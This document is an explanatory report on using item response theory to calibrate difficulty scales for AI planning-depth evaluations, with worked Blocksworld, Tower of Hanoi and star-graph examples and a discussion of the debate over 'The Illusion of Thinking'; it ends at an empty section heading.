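# Calibrating planning-depth evaluations with item response theory

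## Item response theory and planning problems explained

Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models that use right and wrong answers to estimate each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty on the same scale. Many large testing programmes use it to build and score their exams, as Livingston (2020) notes in *Basic Concepts of Item Response Theory*. Over the past decade, researchers have also applied it to artificial intelligence, with AI models as the test-takers and benchmark questions as the exam.

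Planning is among the abilities that such benchmarks try to measure. A planning problem asks for a sequence of actions that leads from a given situation to a desired one, and some problems require a solver to think through many more steps than others. A planning-depth evaluation tests how many steps an AI model can handle. Its designers would like a difficulty scale that shows how many steps of thought each problem takes. IRT produces a difficulty scale from the answers alone. Whether that scale corresponds to the number of steps is harder to establish, and depends on the details of planning problems and of the IRT equations.

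### Planning problems

A classical planning problem describes a world as a list of facts, each true or false. A state assigns true or false to every fact. Actions change the state, and each has preconditions, the facts that must hold before it can be taken, and effects, the facts it makes true or false. The problem also specifies an initial state and a goal, the facts that must hold at the end. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to a state where the goal holds, with each action's preconditions met when it is taken.

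The standard small example is Blocksworld: some blocks, a table and a hand that holds one block at a time. The hand can pick up a block from the table, put one down, unstack a block from another or stack it on another, and it can only take a block with nothing on top. Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022), in *PlanBench*, a set of planning tests for language models, give this case. The blue block sits on the orange one, the red and yellow blocks stand on the table, and the goal is to have orange on blue. The hand cannot start with orange, because blue covers it. So the plan has four actions:

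1. unstack blue from orange
2. put blue down
3. pick up orange
4. stack orange on blue

Other plans have the same length. The solver could put the blue block on the red or yellow block and build from there, since the goal involves only the orange and blue blocks.

Researchers write such problems in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. *PDDL* (Ghallab, Howe and colleagues, 1998) introduced the language for a planning competition. It was meant to express only the "physics" of a domain, meaning which facts there are, which actions are possible and what they do. It deliberately left out advice on how to solve the problems. A domain file holds the actions and the types of fact, and a task file holds the objects, the initial state and the goal. Given both files, a program can check a proposed plan action by action and report whether it is valid.

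That verdict still depends on what the tester asked for. In another PlanBench case the shortest plan has four actions, and GPT-4 took six, moving a block it could have left alone. This counted as a success because the task accepted any valid plan, but it would have failed a separate PlanBench task that requires an optimal plan. The choice of criterion can change which problems look hard. In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3 Pro some Blocksworld problems in which each tower held one block needed for the goal, and others in which each tower held two. The success rate was about 58% on both, but the model found a shortest plan for 21% of the one-block problems and only 10% of the two-block problems. The two-block problems therefore look harder only if the tester requires a shortest plan.

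The length of the shortest plan is often easy to work out. For the simpler of their problems, where each needed block has a tower to itself and the bottom block of the goal tower already stands on the table, Bohnet and colleagues use a formula:

shortest plan = 2 × (blocks lying on top of needed blocks) + 2 × (needed blocks − 1)

Each covering block adds an unstack and a put-down to the plan, and each needed block after the first adds a pick-up and a stack. Planning depth, the fewest steps a solver must look ahead to choose its next action correctly, can be far smaller than plan length.

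Both the problems and the solvers now vary widely. PlanBench's Blocksworld tasks have at most 5 blocks and 16 actions. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) includes tasks with up to 477 blocks, some with plans of more than 1,000 actions. Of its 45 Blocksworld tasks, GPT-3.5 solved none, GPT-4.1 solved 3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 34. The best of three conventional planning programs solved 29.

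### From a table of answers to a scale

Psychometricians, who study the measurement of mental abilities, call each scored question an item and whoever or whatever answers it a respondent. In AI evaluations, a respondent is a model run with a stated prompt and reasoning budget, because changing either can change the answers. The response matrix has one row per respondent and one column per item, with a 1 for each success and a 0 for each failure.

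Most benchmarks report the average of each row, which mixes the respondent's ability with the difficulty of the items. A score of 60% might come from a weak model on easy problems or a strong one on hard problems. Column averages have the same flaw, because an item that 60% of respondents solve may be easy or may have been given to strong respondents. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, add that average accuracy treats all questions alike, whether nearly every model gets them right or they separate the models sharply.

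IRT splits the two influences apart. Its simplest version, the Rasch model, gives each respondent an ability θ and each item a difficulty b, and makes the chance of success depend only on the gap between them:

P = σ(θ − b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

The S-shaped function σ turns any number into a probability. When ability equals difficulty, P is 0.50. P is 0.73 when ability is one unit above difficulty and 0.27 when it is one unit below. The graph of P against θ for a given item is its response curve.

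Take three AI models with abilities 0, 1 and 2, and four Blocksworld items. In each item the solver must move one block onto another that stands alone on the table, and zero, one, two or three other blocks cover the block it has to move. By the formula above, the shortest plans have 2, 4, 6 and 8 actions. Suppose that calibration, the estimation of item difficulties from a response matrix, has produced the values −1, 0, 1 and 2. (These are toy numbers. A frontier model of 2026 would solve all four items almost every time.)

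| | 2 actions (b = −1) | 4 actions (b = 0) | 6 actions (b = 1) | 8 actions (b = 2) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (θ = 0) | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 40% |
| Model B (θ = 1) | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 60% |
| Model C (θ = 2) | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 77% |

If B now takes only the two easiest items and C only the two hardest, B's expected score is 81% and C's is 62%. The raw percentages put the weaker model well ahead, though neither model's ability has changed. Under the Rasch model, the two abilities can still be compared because item difficulty cancels out of the ratio between two respondents' odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). For example, B's odds are 2.72 times A's on the four-action item, and they are still 2.72 times A's on the eight-action item, where both models do much worse. If the Rasch model fits, a tester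 can therefore compare two respondents using any items of known difficulty, even if they never took the same ones.

When all models answer the same items, item response theory adds almost nothing to a ranking by average score. Truong, Tu and colleagues, in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation*, fitted the Rasch model to the answers of 183 language models on more than 78,000 questions. On one of their datasets, estimated ability and average score had a correlation of 0.99 and ranked the models identically. This is expected, because under the Rasch model the number of correct answers holds all the information about ability that a set of responses contains, regardless of which items were correct. *Models*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement from Stanford AIMS Lab, proves the converse: if success depends only on the gap between ability and difficulty, and the number of correct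 answers holds all the information about ability, then the curve must be the Rasch curve. Reporting a bare average as a measure of ability therefore, in effect, assumes the Rasch model.

The average does not give the positions of the items, which are the other half of the output and the half of interest for planning depth.

### Discrimination and guessing

The Rasch model gives every item a response curve of the same steepness, and real items rarely oblige. The two-parameter logistic model (2PL) adds a discrimination a for each item:

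P = σ(a(θ − b))

A respondent whose ability is one unit above an item's difficulty succeeds with probability 0.88 if the item's discrimination, a, is 2, and with probability 0.62 if a is 0.5. The higher an item's discrimination, the more sharply it separates respondents near its difficulty, and the narrower the range of abilities over which it separates them.

The extra parameter affects scoring. Suppose the four items have discriminations 1, 2, 0.5 and 1. One model solves the first and second items, and another solves the first and third, so both score 50%. But the 2PL estimates ability from the sum of the discriminations of the solved items, which is 3 for the first model and 1.5 for the second, so their ability estimates differ. In *Position*, Jo and Wilson (2026) take this as a sign that accuracy and IRT rest on different theories of capability, and they say evaluators should state which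 one they hold.

When steepness varies between items, their response curves can cross. Suppose one item has a = 2 and b = 0.5, and another has a = 0.5 and b = 0. A respondent at θ = 0 has a 27% chance of success on the steep item and 50% on the flat one. At θ = 2, the chances are 95% and 73%. The steep item is harder for the weaker respondent and easier for the stronger one, so the two items have no fixed order of difficulty. A step count that is a property of the planning problem itself must rank two problems the same way for every respondent.

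The three-parameter model (3PL) makes room for lucky guesses with a floor c, below which the chance of success never falls:

P = c + (1 − c) σ(a(θ − b))

On a multiple-choice question with four options, c is around 0.25. A respondent whose ability equals the difficulty then succeeds 62.5% of the time, so b is no longer the ability at which the chance of success is 50%. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks*, consider the guessing parameter inappropriate where a random player would score poorly, as in a video game. The same is true of most items that ask for a full plan. In the PlanBench case with the blue and orange blocks, a solver that picked at random among the legal moves would reach the goal in four actions about 2% of the time. If the item asked only for the best first move, the same solver would be right one time in three, because only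 three moves are legal. Testers should therefore choose an item response model that suits the question format.

### What the models assume

All these equations rest on three assumptions, which Wallmark and Wiberg (2025), in *The Bit Scale*, set out in their standard form.

Unidimensionality is the assumption that a single number per respondent, θ, accounts for its pattern of successes. But data can be statistically one-dimensional without a single ability behind them, as Reise, Du and colleagues (2021) stress in *Matching IRT Models to Patient-Reported Outcomes Constructs*. Bohnet and colleagues, for example, shuffle the facts in their Blocksworld problem files, so a solver has to reconstruct each tower from scattered lines before it can plan. If skill at reconstructing towers and skill at planning increase together from one AI model to the next, one θ will fit both, and the fit won't show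 which skill θ measures.

Local independence means that once a model's ability is known, its success on one item doesn't help predict its success on another. The probabilities can therefore be multiplied, so model A solves both the two-action and the four-action item with probability 0.73 × 0.50, or about 0.37. If both items use the same starting arrangement, a model that misreads it fails both, and the product is wrong. Reise and colleagues describe how such pairs inflate the discriminations and pull the scale towards what the pair has in common and away from what the whole test shares.

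Monotonicity requires that the chance of success rise with ability. An item with a wrong answer key violates this, because the most able respondents are the most likely to give the right answer and be marked wrong. In a 2PL fit, such an item has a negative discrimination.

For AI models, the most doubtful of these assumptions is that errors are independent. Jo and Wilson argue that current systems violate it systematically, because changes in wording, sampling settings or surrounding context shift their performance in a consistent direction, whereas the equations allow only for random noise. Takayama and Shimizu are suitably cautious about θ, which they interpret as a measure of performance on one benchmark run in one way, not of reasoning in general.

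### A scale without a zero

Even a perfect fit determines abilities and difficulties only relative to one another. If we add 10 to every ability and every difficulty in the toy example, the models move to 10, 11 and 12 and the items to 9, 10, 11 and 12, but every probability in the table stays the same because (θ + 10) − (b + 10) = θ − b. No set of answers, however large, could favour one version over the other. Software therefore chooses a zero point by convention, for instance by setting the average ability or the average difficulty to zero.

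The scale's unit is also not defined in terms of actions or steps. Takayama and Shimizu show that in the 2PL, multiplying the whole scale by any factor and dividing the discriminations by the same factor again leaves every prediction unchanged. The Rasch model does fix the unit, by holding discrimination at 1, but it defines the unit in odds, so an item one unit harder divides every respondent's odds of success by 2.72.

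Wallmark and Wiberg go further, pointing out that any transformation that keeps the order of the respondents is allowed, as long as the response curves change shape to compensate. If T = e^θ and D = e^b, the Rasch formula becomes P = T / (T + D), which makes exactly the same predictions. The four difficulties, evenly spaced at −1, 0, 1 and 2, become 0.37, 1, 2.72 and 7.39. Both scales fit the answers equally well, even though each extra covering block adds the same amount of difficulty on the original scale and far more than the previous block on the new one.

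The AIMS Lab chapter partly defends even spacing. If success rates across the whole grid of models and items meet certain consistency conditions, then there is a scale on which ability and difficulty combine by subtraction, and differences along it are meaningful. With people, these conditions have to be assumed, because nobody can ask the same person the same question a hundred times and get a hundred fresh answers. A tester can do this with an AI model and so check the conditions directly. Even if they hold, the scale's zero is still arbitrary, as on the Celsius scale, where 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. Steps, by contrast, are a count, so eight is twice four, zero means none, and negative values are impossible.

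A natural zero and unit are not enough either. Wallmark and Wiberg construct a scale that has both, measured in bits, the unit of information. Each right-or-wrong item with no guessing contributes up to 2 bits, so the toy test runs from 0 to 8, and model A is at about 3.5. That figure describes how much uncertainty about the answers the test resolves between the bottom of the scale and A's position. A fifth such item would raise the maximum to 10 regardless of the length of its shortest plan.

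In the toy test, difficulty rose by one unit with each extra covering block. Each block adds two actions to the plan, but it also adds a fact to the problem file and lengthens the tower that the solver must piece together. The rule for choosing the next move stays the same throughout, which is to take off the top block if something covers the one you need. The response matrix contains only ones and zeros, so it can't show whether the added difficulty comes from the extra actions, the extra fact or the longer tower. A tester needs more than the matrix to read a difficulty as a number of steps.

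## What counts as a step of planning

To interpret a difficulty as a number of steps, an evaluator must decide which steps to count. These can be steps in the plan, in the search that finds it, in writing out the answer or in the model's internal computation. For a single puzzle, these counts can range from zero to several hundred.

### Length, depth and breadth

Plan length is the number of actions in the shortest plan, and planning depth is the fewest steps of look-ahead needed to choose the next action correctly. Breadth is the number of options at each choice, and it determines how fast the search grows with each step of look-ahead. With three options at every turn, looking four steps ahead means considering up to 81 sequences. Execution length is the number of actions the solver must write out, which depends on the answer format as much as on the problem. If a tester asks only for the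 first move, the execution length is one, however long the plan is.

Latent computation is the work a model does before it produces any visible output. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token takes one forward pass, a single run through the network's fixed stack of layers. A model that writes out its reasoning can spread a long calculation over thousands of passes, but a model that must answer immediately has to do the whole calculation in one pass.

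The Blocksworld problem with blue on orange has a plan length of 4, and three moves are legal at the start. A solver that searches forward using only the rules would have to look four actions ahead to reach the goal, but one that always clears whatever covers the block it needs doesn't have to look ahead at all. If the tester accepts any valid plan, no first move is wrong, because the hand can always put the block back.

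The counts differ much more in the Tower of Hanoi. A stack of n disks stands on the first of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The solver must move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. All the other disks must move to the middle peg before the largest can move, and then they must all move again to end up on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so the shortest plan has 2^n − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks, 255 for eight and more than a million for twenty.

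Yet a fixed rule gives all of those moves. On odd-numbered turns, the smallest disk moves, always in the same direction around the pegs. That direction depends on whether the number of disks is odd or even. On even-numbered turns, the rule makes the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk. With three disks numbered from smallest to largest, it moves disks 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2 and 1 to solve the puzzle.

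A Tower of Hanoi solver who knows a rule for choosing each move looks zero moves ahead, however many disks there are. With eight disks, a solver who works by subgoals ("to move eight disks, first move seven") must track up to eight nested goals, and a blind search would have to go 255 moves deep. The eight-disk puzzle can therefore have a depth of 0, 8 or 255, depending on the solver's method.

Some problems have no such rule. In a star graph, several paths of equal length run outwards from a centre, and the solver must find the one that ends at a given target. The table compares the three problems.

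| | Plan length | Legal first moves | Look-ahead in a blind search | Look-ahead with a good method | Execution length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, orange onto blue | 4 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 4 actions |
| Tower of Hanoi, 8 disks | 255 | 2 | 255 | 0 | 255 moves |
| Star graph, 5 branches of 5 nodes | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 node |

The execution length in the last row is 1 because the usual version of the task requires only the first node on the path.

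### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, set off a public argument by using the number of moves as a measure of complexity. It tested reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, on the puzzles Tower of Hanoi, Blocksworld, Checker Jumping and River Crossing. In Checker Jumping, two rows of coloured checkers swap sides by slides and jumps. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be near another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.

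The team gradually increased the size of each puzzle and took 25 samples per size from each model, with a budget of up to 64,000 tokens for most of them. A simulator checked every move, and any valid solution counted. Ordinary models did as well as their reasoning counterparts or better on small puzzles. The reasoning models did better on medium ones, and beyond a certain size the accuracy of both fell to nearly zero. On the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. Near the point of collapse they also wrote less reasoning, although most of their token budget was unused. Even putting a solution algorithm in the prompt didn't help.

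Sceptics took the results as proof that such models do not really reason. One such reading, *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* in Communications of the ACM, concedes that many people also make mistakes on the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks.

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written mostly by the AI model Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) blamed the design of the tests. At about 10 tokens per move, a budget of 64,000 tokens runs out at 12 or 13 disks, and models sometimes said they were stopping to keep the answer short. Lawsen instead asked for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. In only a few trials, several models almost always succeeded in under 5,000 tokens, while listing all 32,767 moves would have taken about 330,000. Lawsen also pointed out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, so the original study had marked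 models down for failing to solve impossible puzzles.

Lawsen's remaining objection was that the measure, the minimum number of moves, confuses carrying out a solution with finding one. Shojaee and colleagues call this number "compositional depth"; this report calls it plan length. Lawsen argued that each Hanoi move takes a small, constant amount of work, while in Blocksworld the number of possible moves grows with the square of the number of blocks, and finding a shortest plan is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves all large cases efficiently.

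In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues responded to their critics by dropping the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. They also showed that output limits could not explain the collapse, since with eight disks the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255. Lawsen's own figures support this, because a complete eight-disk answer needs about 2,550 tokens, or 4% of the budget. Lawsen accepts that the collapse came well before the limit and argues instead that models misjudge their limits and stop early, but stopping early doesn't explain a wrong move at move 40.

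*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025), an independent replication, also tested the output-limit explanation by having Gemini 2.5 Pro attempt the Tower of Hanoi a few moves per request. The model still broke down at around eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns, problems began at four disks. The copies mostly made legal moves but went back and forth without making progress, so at least some of the failures came from choosing moves rather than writing them down.

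Lawsen has the better case on how to measure complexity, and the Apple data support it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the 31-move Hanoi puzzle almost every time but failed the 11-move River Crossing puzzle with three pairs. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found the same mismatch between move count and difficulty within River Crossing alone. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably took 100 pairs across in up to 200 moves with a boat for four. The hardest cases for it were four and five pairs with a boat for three, which need far fewer crossings but allow very few safe moves.

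Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the models had seen few large River Crossing puzzles in training, but they did not test this. In their revised paper, they say that the number of moves is mostly useful for tracking a model within one puzzle, not for comparing puzzles. This narrower claim is sensible, but putting different puzzles on a common difficulty scale requires comparing them.

### Failing without having to plan

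The most informative result in the dispute is that giving the models the algorithm didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues conclude that the models have trouble following logical steps as well as finding them. This inference is weak for Checker Jumping, because the algorithm in that prompt is a backtracking search, so the model still had to find the solution by trying each possible move in turn. The Hanoi algorithm does determine every move, but the model has to keep track of its nested subgoals.

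Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, removed even that burden. They asked three reasoning models for the first c moves of a ten-disk puzzle and gave them a rule for choosing the disk to move on each turn: write the turn number in binary, and the position of its last 1 gives the disk. They also shuffled the disk labels so that a memorised solution would not help. Accuracy still fell sharply as c grew.

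The decline followed a curve that Raju and Netrapalli derive from small errors building up in the model's attention mechanism, which picks out the relevant parts of the earlier text. Other mechanisms might produce a similar curve, so the fit doesn't prove that these errors are the cause. Whatever the cause, accuracy fell with length even though the rule made looking ahead unnecessary, so a drop in accuracy as disks are added cannot by itself show a limit on planning depth.

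Testers can separate the two kinds of failure by changing what they ask for. *LEAD* (2026) gives the model the optimal strategy for the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, and requires it to write the new position after every move. A grader can then distinguish a badly chosen move from a good move whose result the model recorded wrongly. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) breaks the twenty-disk Tower of Hanoi into single steps and completes more than one million moves without a mistake. The length of this plan doesn't measure planning depth, because no step required more than the next move.

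Newer models still lose accuracy sharply as puzzles grow. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine puzzles. Accuracy was high on small puzzles and often fell by more than 50% beyond a threshold that differed from puzzle to puzzle. Their formula for the Tower of Hanoi predicts a sharp fall even if the chance of an error on each move stays constant, because each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves. They nevertheless interpret an abrupt collapse as a sign of pattern matching, because they expect real reasoning to fade gradually. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved most of the large Blocksworld tasks set by Corrêa and colleagues, some of which needed more than 1,000 actions, so there is also no general ceiling on plan length.

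### Star graphs: depth by construction

A test of planning depth needs problems in which the first move depends on something far ahead and no simple rule can find that move without looking ahead. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) uses star graphs with k branches of m nodes each. The model receives the links between nodes in random order, along with the names of the centre and the target, which is the last node of one branch. It must name the first node after the centre on the path to the target.

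All branches have the same length and shape, and the node names are random numbers, so nothing near the centre shows which branch is right. The solver can work forwards along all branches at once, or backwards from the target along a single path. According to Xu and colleagues' analysis, either method takes m sequential steps. Breadth (k) and depth (m) can be set independently, and execution length is always one node.

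The team wanted to know how many of these steps a model can take in a single forward pass, with no written reasoning. They trained a small model from scratch and fine-tuned larger ones. Each training run used graphs of a single depth and gave feedback only on the final answer. They could not fine-tune GPT-5.4, so they switched off its reasoning and put a few solved examples in the prompt. A model counted as capable at a given depth if it clearly beat guessing for at least one of five values of k, ranging from 2 to 10.

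| Model and conditions | Greatest depth |
|---|---|
| Small transformer (1.6 million parameters), trained from scratch | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5-32B and Qwen 3-8B, fine-tuned | 4 |
| Qwen 3-32B and GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, examples in the prompt | 7 |
| Best models trained at depth 5, then tested on deeper graphs | 8 |
| Models trained to write out the path | 20 (the most tried) |

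Graph size doesn't explain the ceiling. After fine-tuning, GPT-4o was almost perfect on graphs with ten branches of five nodes (51 nodes in all), but did no better than guessing on graphs with two branches of six nodes (13 in all). A larger model mostly helped with more branches, not greater depth. The small transformer couldn't handle ten branches even at depth 3, while Qwen 2.5-7B handled them perfectly, but both failed at depth 4.

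The depths in the table overstate how far ahead the models can plan reliably. Seven is the greatest depth at which GPT-5.4 still beat guessing, but it was not reliable there. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored at least 0.98 at depth 4 but between 0.36 and 0.76 at depth 6, depending on the number of branches. An IRT difficulty defined by a 50% chance of success would put the limit at a different depth. Results near the limit also varied irregularly with the number of branches. Qwen 3-32B mastered depth 5 for four and five branches but not for two, three or ten.

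The ceiling is not a fixed property of the architecture. In earlier work that Xu and colleagues discuss, Saparov and colleagues trained small models on a mixture of shallow and deep graphs, and the models reached at least 15 steps in one forward pass. The newer models had no way to discover the method when every training problem had the same depth and only a complete solution earned feedback. Of the errors Qwen 2.5-7B made on graphs beyond its training depth, 95% named a node on the correct branch, but not the first one. A matrix of ones and zeros records these near misses the same way as any other error.

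Xu and colleagues argue that shallow heuristics can earn a respectable score in Blocksworld, so they chose star graphs instead. They do not test this claim, but the toy items from the previous section show how it could happen, since always taking off the top block solves all four without any look-ahead. A model that passes the 8-action item may have planned eight actions ahead or applied that rule four times. In a star graph, a model that consistently beats guessing must have connected the target to the centre somehow.

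Even here, the number of steps depends on the method we assume the solver uses. A solver working backwards reaches the first node one link before the centre, so m − 1 steps are enough, and the team leaves out graphs with m = 2 because the answer is right next to the target. More seriously, m steps in sequence are necessary only if the solver follows the links one by one. A solver that joined neighbouring links in parallel, first into pairs, then fours, then eights, could span an eight-link path in three rounds. The construction guarantees that the answer depends on the whole path, but it doesn't determine how many rounds of computation a network needs to connect that path.

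### Evidence from inside the models

Researchers have also looked for plans in hidden states, the numbers a model computes as it processes each token. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small add-on networks to predict a model's final answer from its hidden states while it was still reasoning. One task was to decide whether a digit occurs an odd or even number of times in a list. The predictions were right about half the time, no better than chance, until the model had counted the last digit, when accuracy jumped above 90%. On simpler tasks, the early hidden states held a rough hint of the answer. The team concludes that models mostly take one local step after another without a precise overall plan.

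Other tasks give longer horizons. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (*Internal Planning in Language Models*, 2025) measured how much information hidden states share with later ones. They found that the horizon grows when the task requires it, and that models keep information about correct continuations they don't end up using. But this sharing doesn't show that the model acts on the information.

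Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) apply a stricter test in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*. They count a model as planning only if its hidden state encodes a later word and suppressing that encoding changes both the later word and the words leading up to it. An earlier group's analysis indicated that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans the rhyme of a couplet before it starts the second line. Given the same couplet, the much smaller Gemma-2-2B also produces a rhyme, but Nainani and colleagues found no sign that it had planned one. It settled on the rhyme only at the last word. On programming problems, Gemma switched between planning and improvising, sometimes from one token to the next. So two models can get the same item right with different amounts of look-ahead, and a response matrix would show a 1 for both.

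### Depth belongs to an item and a method

Planning depth is the fewest steps a solver must look ahead to solve a problem. Unlike plan length, which depends only on the problem, it also depends on the methods the solver has. If any method counts, the minimum is zero for every item, since a solver could have memorised the answer. The definition is useful only if the tester specifies the allowed methods, which could be blind search, a particular rule, or anything a model could apply to a freshly generated problem within its reasoning budget.

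This matters for calibration because a standard item response model gives each item a single difficulty for all respondents. Suppose an item asks only for the first move of the eight-disk Hanoi puzzle. A model that knows the rule answers at once, while one that searches blindly must look 255 moves ahead. Fitting the pooled answers of both kinds of model would give one difficulty, b. That value would depend on how many of the models knew the rule and could not be converted into a planning depth for either kind.

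Saying that an item "demands" k steps means that no method in a given class reliably solves such items in fewer than k steps. To support that claim, the tester has to remove local cues from the items and randomise names so that shortcuts and memory don't help. Star graphs come close to meeting this standard for solvers that follow links one at a time, but most Blocksworld and Hanoi items do not.

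Even a correct count of the steps a task requires doesn't establish how difficult the task is. In a star graph of depth 20, a solver that works link by link must trace 20 links, whether or not it is allowed to write them down. Models solved such graphs after just 20 training updates when they reasoned in writing, but none got past depth 8 without written reasoning.

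## How AI benchmarks are calibrated, and how many models this takes

IRT estimates an item's difficulty only from the models' answers, regardless of how an evaluator counts the item's steps. The precision of that estimate depends mainly on how many different models took the test. Exam boards typically calibrate on thousands of test-takers, while AI evaluators often have fewer than 200 models.

### From answers to difficulties

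Calibration begins with the response matrix. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, a UK AI Security Institute study, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested 192 chat models on eight safety benchmarks. Most models answered every item once, in at most 1,024 tokens. The team then dropped answers that the automatic graders couldn't score and items on which all models had the same result, leaving 5,067 of 5,255 items.

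Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) left reasoning models out of their main analysis in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, partly because each one comes with extra settings such as reasoning effort. A planning test can hardly exclude these models, so it needs to treat the same model at different reasoning budgets as different respondents, each with its own row in the response matrix.

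Next, the evaluator fixes the scale, usually by giving the abilities in some reference group a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. Takayama and Shimizu do this separately for each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, so difficulties can't be compared across subjects. If an evaluator later recalibrates with a stronger reference group and again sets its mean to zero, every difficulty will be lower, even though no problem has become easier.

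Fitting means finding the parameters that make the observed answers most probable. Suppose the three toy models, A, B and C, have abilities 0, 1 and 2, and that B and C solve a new item while A fails it. Under the Rasch model, the best-fitting difficulty is the one at which the expected number of successes equals the observed number, which is 2 here. At b = 0.2, the three chances of success are 0.45, 0.69 and 0.86, which add up to 2. In practice, the evaluator doesn't know the abilities either, so Takayama and Shimizu's procedure estimates abilities with the item parameters held fixed, then item parameters with the abilities held fixed, and repeats until the values converge.

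If all three models solve the item, no finite difficulty fits best. The best-fitting b would make the expected number of successes equal 3, but that number is below 3 for every finite b. The chance that all three succeed is 0.990 at b = −5 and 0.99993 at b = −10, and it keeps rising as b falls, so the estimate goes to minus infinity. For an item that every model fails, it goes to plus infinity. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe a similar problem with discrimination in the 2PL. When all the stronger models pass an item and all the weaker ones fail it, a steeper curve always fits better, so the estimated discrimination grows without limit.

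For a planning-depth test, this removes both ends of the scale. Suppose every model solves the two-step items and none solves the fifty-step items. The response matrix then shows that the two-step items' difficulty is below every model's ability and the fifty-step items' difficulty is above it, but not by how much. Five-hundred-step items would produce the same all-wrong responses as fifty-step items.

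### Checking the fit

Some checks need only the response matrix. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) computes 4p(1 − p) for each item, where p is the share of attempts that succeed. The result is 1 if half the attempts succeed and 0 if all or none do, so a low average is a sign that most items barely separate the models. The study also checks whether its fitting software has converged. Convergence shows that the software has solved the equations, but the equations may still describe the models badly.

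A better test of the Rasch model is to predict answers it wasn't fitted to. Truong and colleagues withheld part of their matrix of answers by 183 language models, fitted the Rasch model to the rest and predicted the missing entries. Given one right and one wrong withheld answer, the fitted model assigned the higher chance of success to the right one about 83% of the time, averaged over 22 datasets, compared with 50% for guessing.

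An evaluator can also compare how well different response curves fit the data. In the AI Security Institute study, item discriminations varied roughly tenfold within each of the eight benchmarks, and statistical tests rejected the Rasch model, which assumes equal discrimination, on all of them. Adding a guessing parameter improved the fit on one benchmark at most. The 2PL was therefore a reasonable choice for those data, although its curves can cross, in which case which of two items is harder depends on the ability of the model being tested.

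### Placing a new model with few items

Once the items have parameters, the evaluator can freeze them and place a new model on the scale with a short test. The best items for this are the most informative ones. In the 2PL, an item's information at ability θ is

I(θ) = a² P(1 − P)

where P is the chance of success at that ability. Information is greatest when P is 0.5, because a near-certain success or failure teaches little. It also grows with the square of the discrimination, so an item with a = 2 is worth four items with a = 1 at its own difficulty. Information adds up across items, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the total.

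Adaptive testing uses this formula to pick the most informative item at the current ability estimate, then records the result, updates the estimate and repeats. The table follows a new model through the toy Blocksworld test, whose items need 2, 4, 6 and 8 actions and have difficulties of −1, 0, 1 and 2. The evaluator assumes beforehand that abilities follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the first estimate is 0.

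| Current estimate | Information: 2 actions | 4 actions | 6 actions | 8 actions | Next item | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 4 actions | solved |
| 0.40 | 0.16 | used | 0.23 | 0.14 | 6 actions | solved |
| 0.84 | 0.12 | used | used | 0.18 | 8 actions | failed |

After three items, the estimate is 0.70, and its standard error has fallen only from 1 to about 0.8. With a hundred items at the model's level, each with a discrimination of 1, the standard error would be about 0.2.

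The method needs items near the model's ability, and a benchmark may not have any. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 11 benchmarks and found that item difficulties rarely exceeded 1, while the best models had abilities well above 3.

Some items use up to 60 times as many tokens as others, so Krumdick and colleagues also divide each item's information by the number of tokens it is expected to use. This cut the tokens needed for a given accuracy from 141,000 to 22,000. In a planning test, dividing by tokens in the same way would favour problems that need little reasoning, which are unlikely to require deep planning.

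### What the applications have validated

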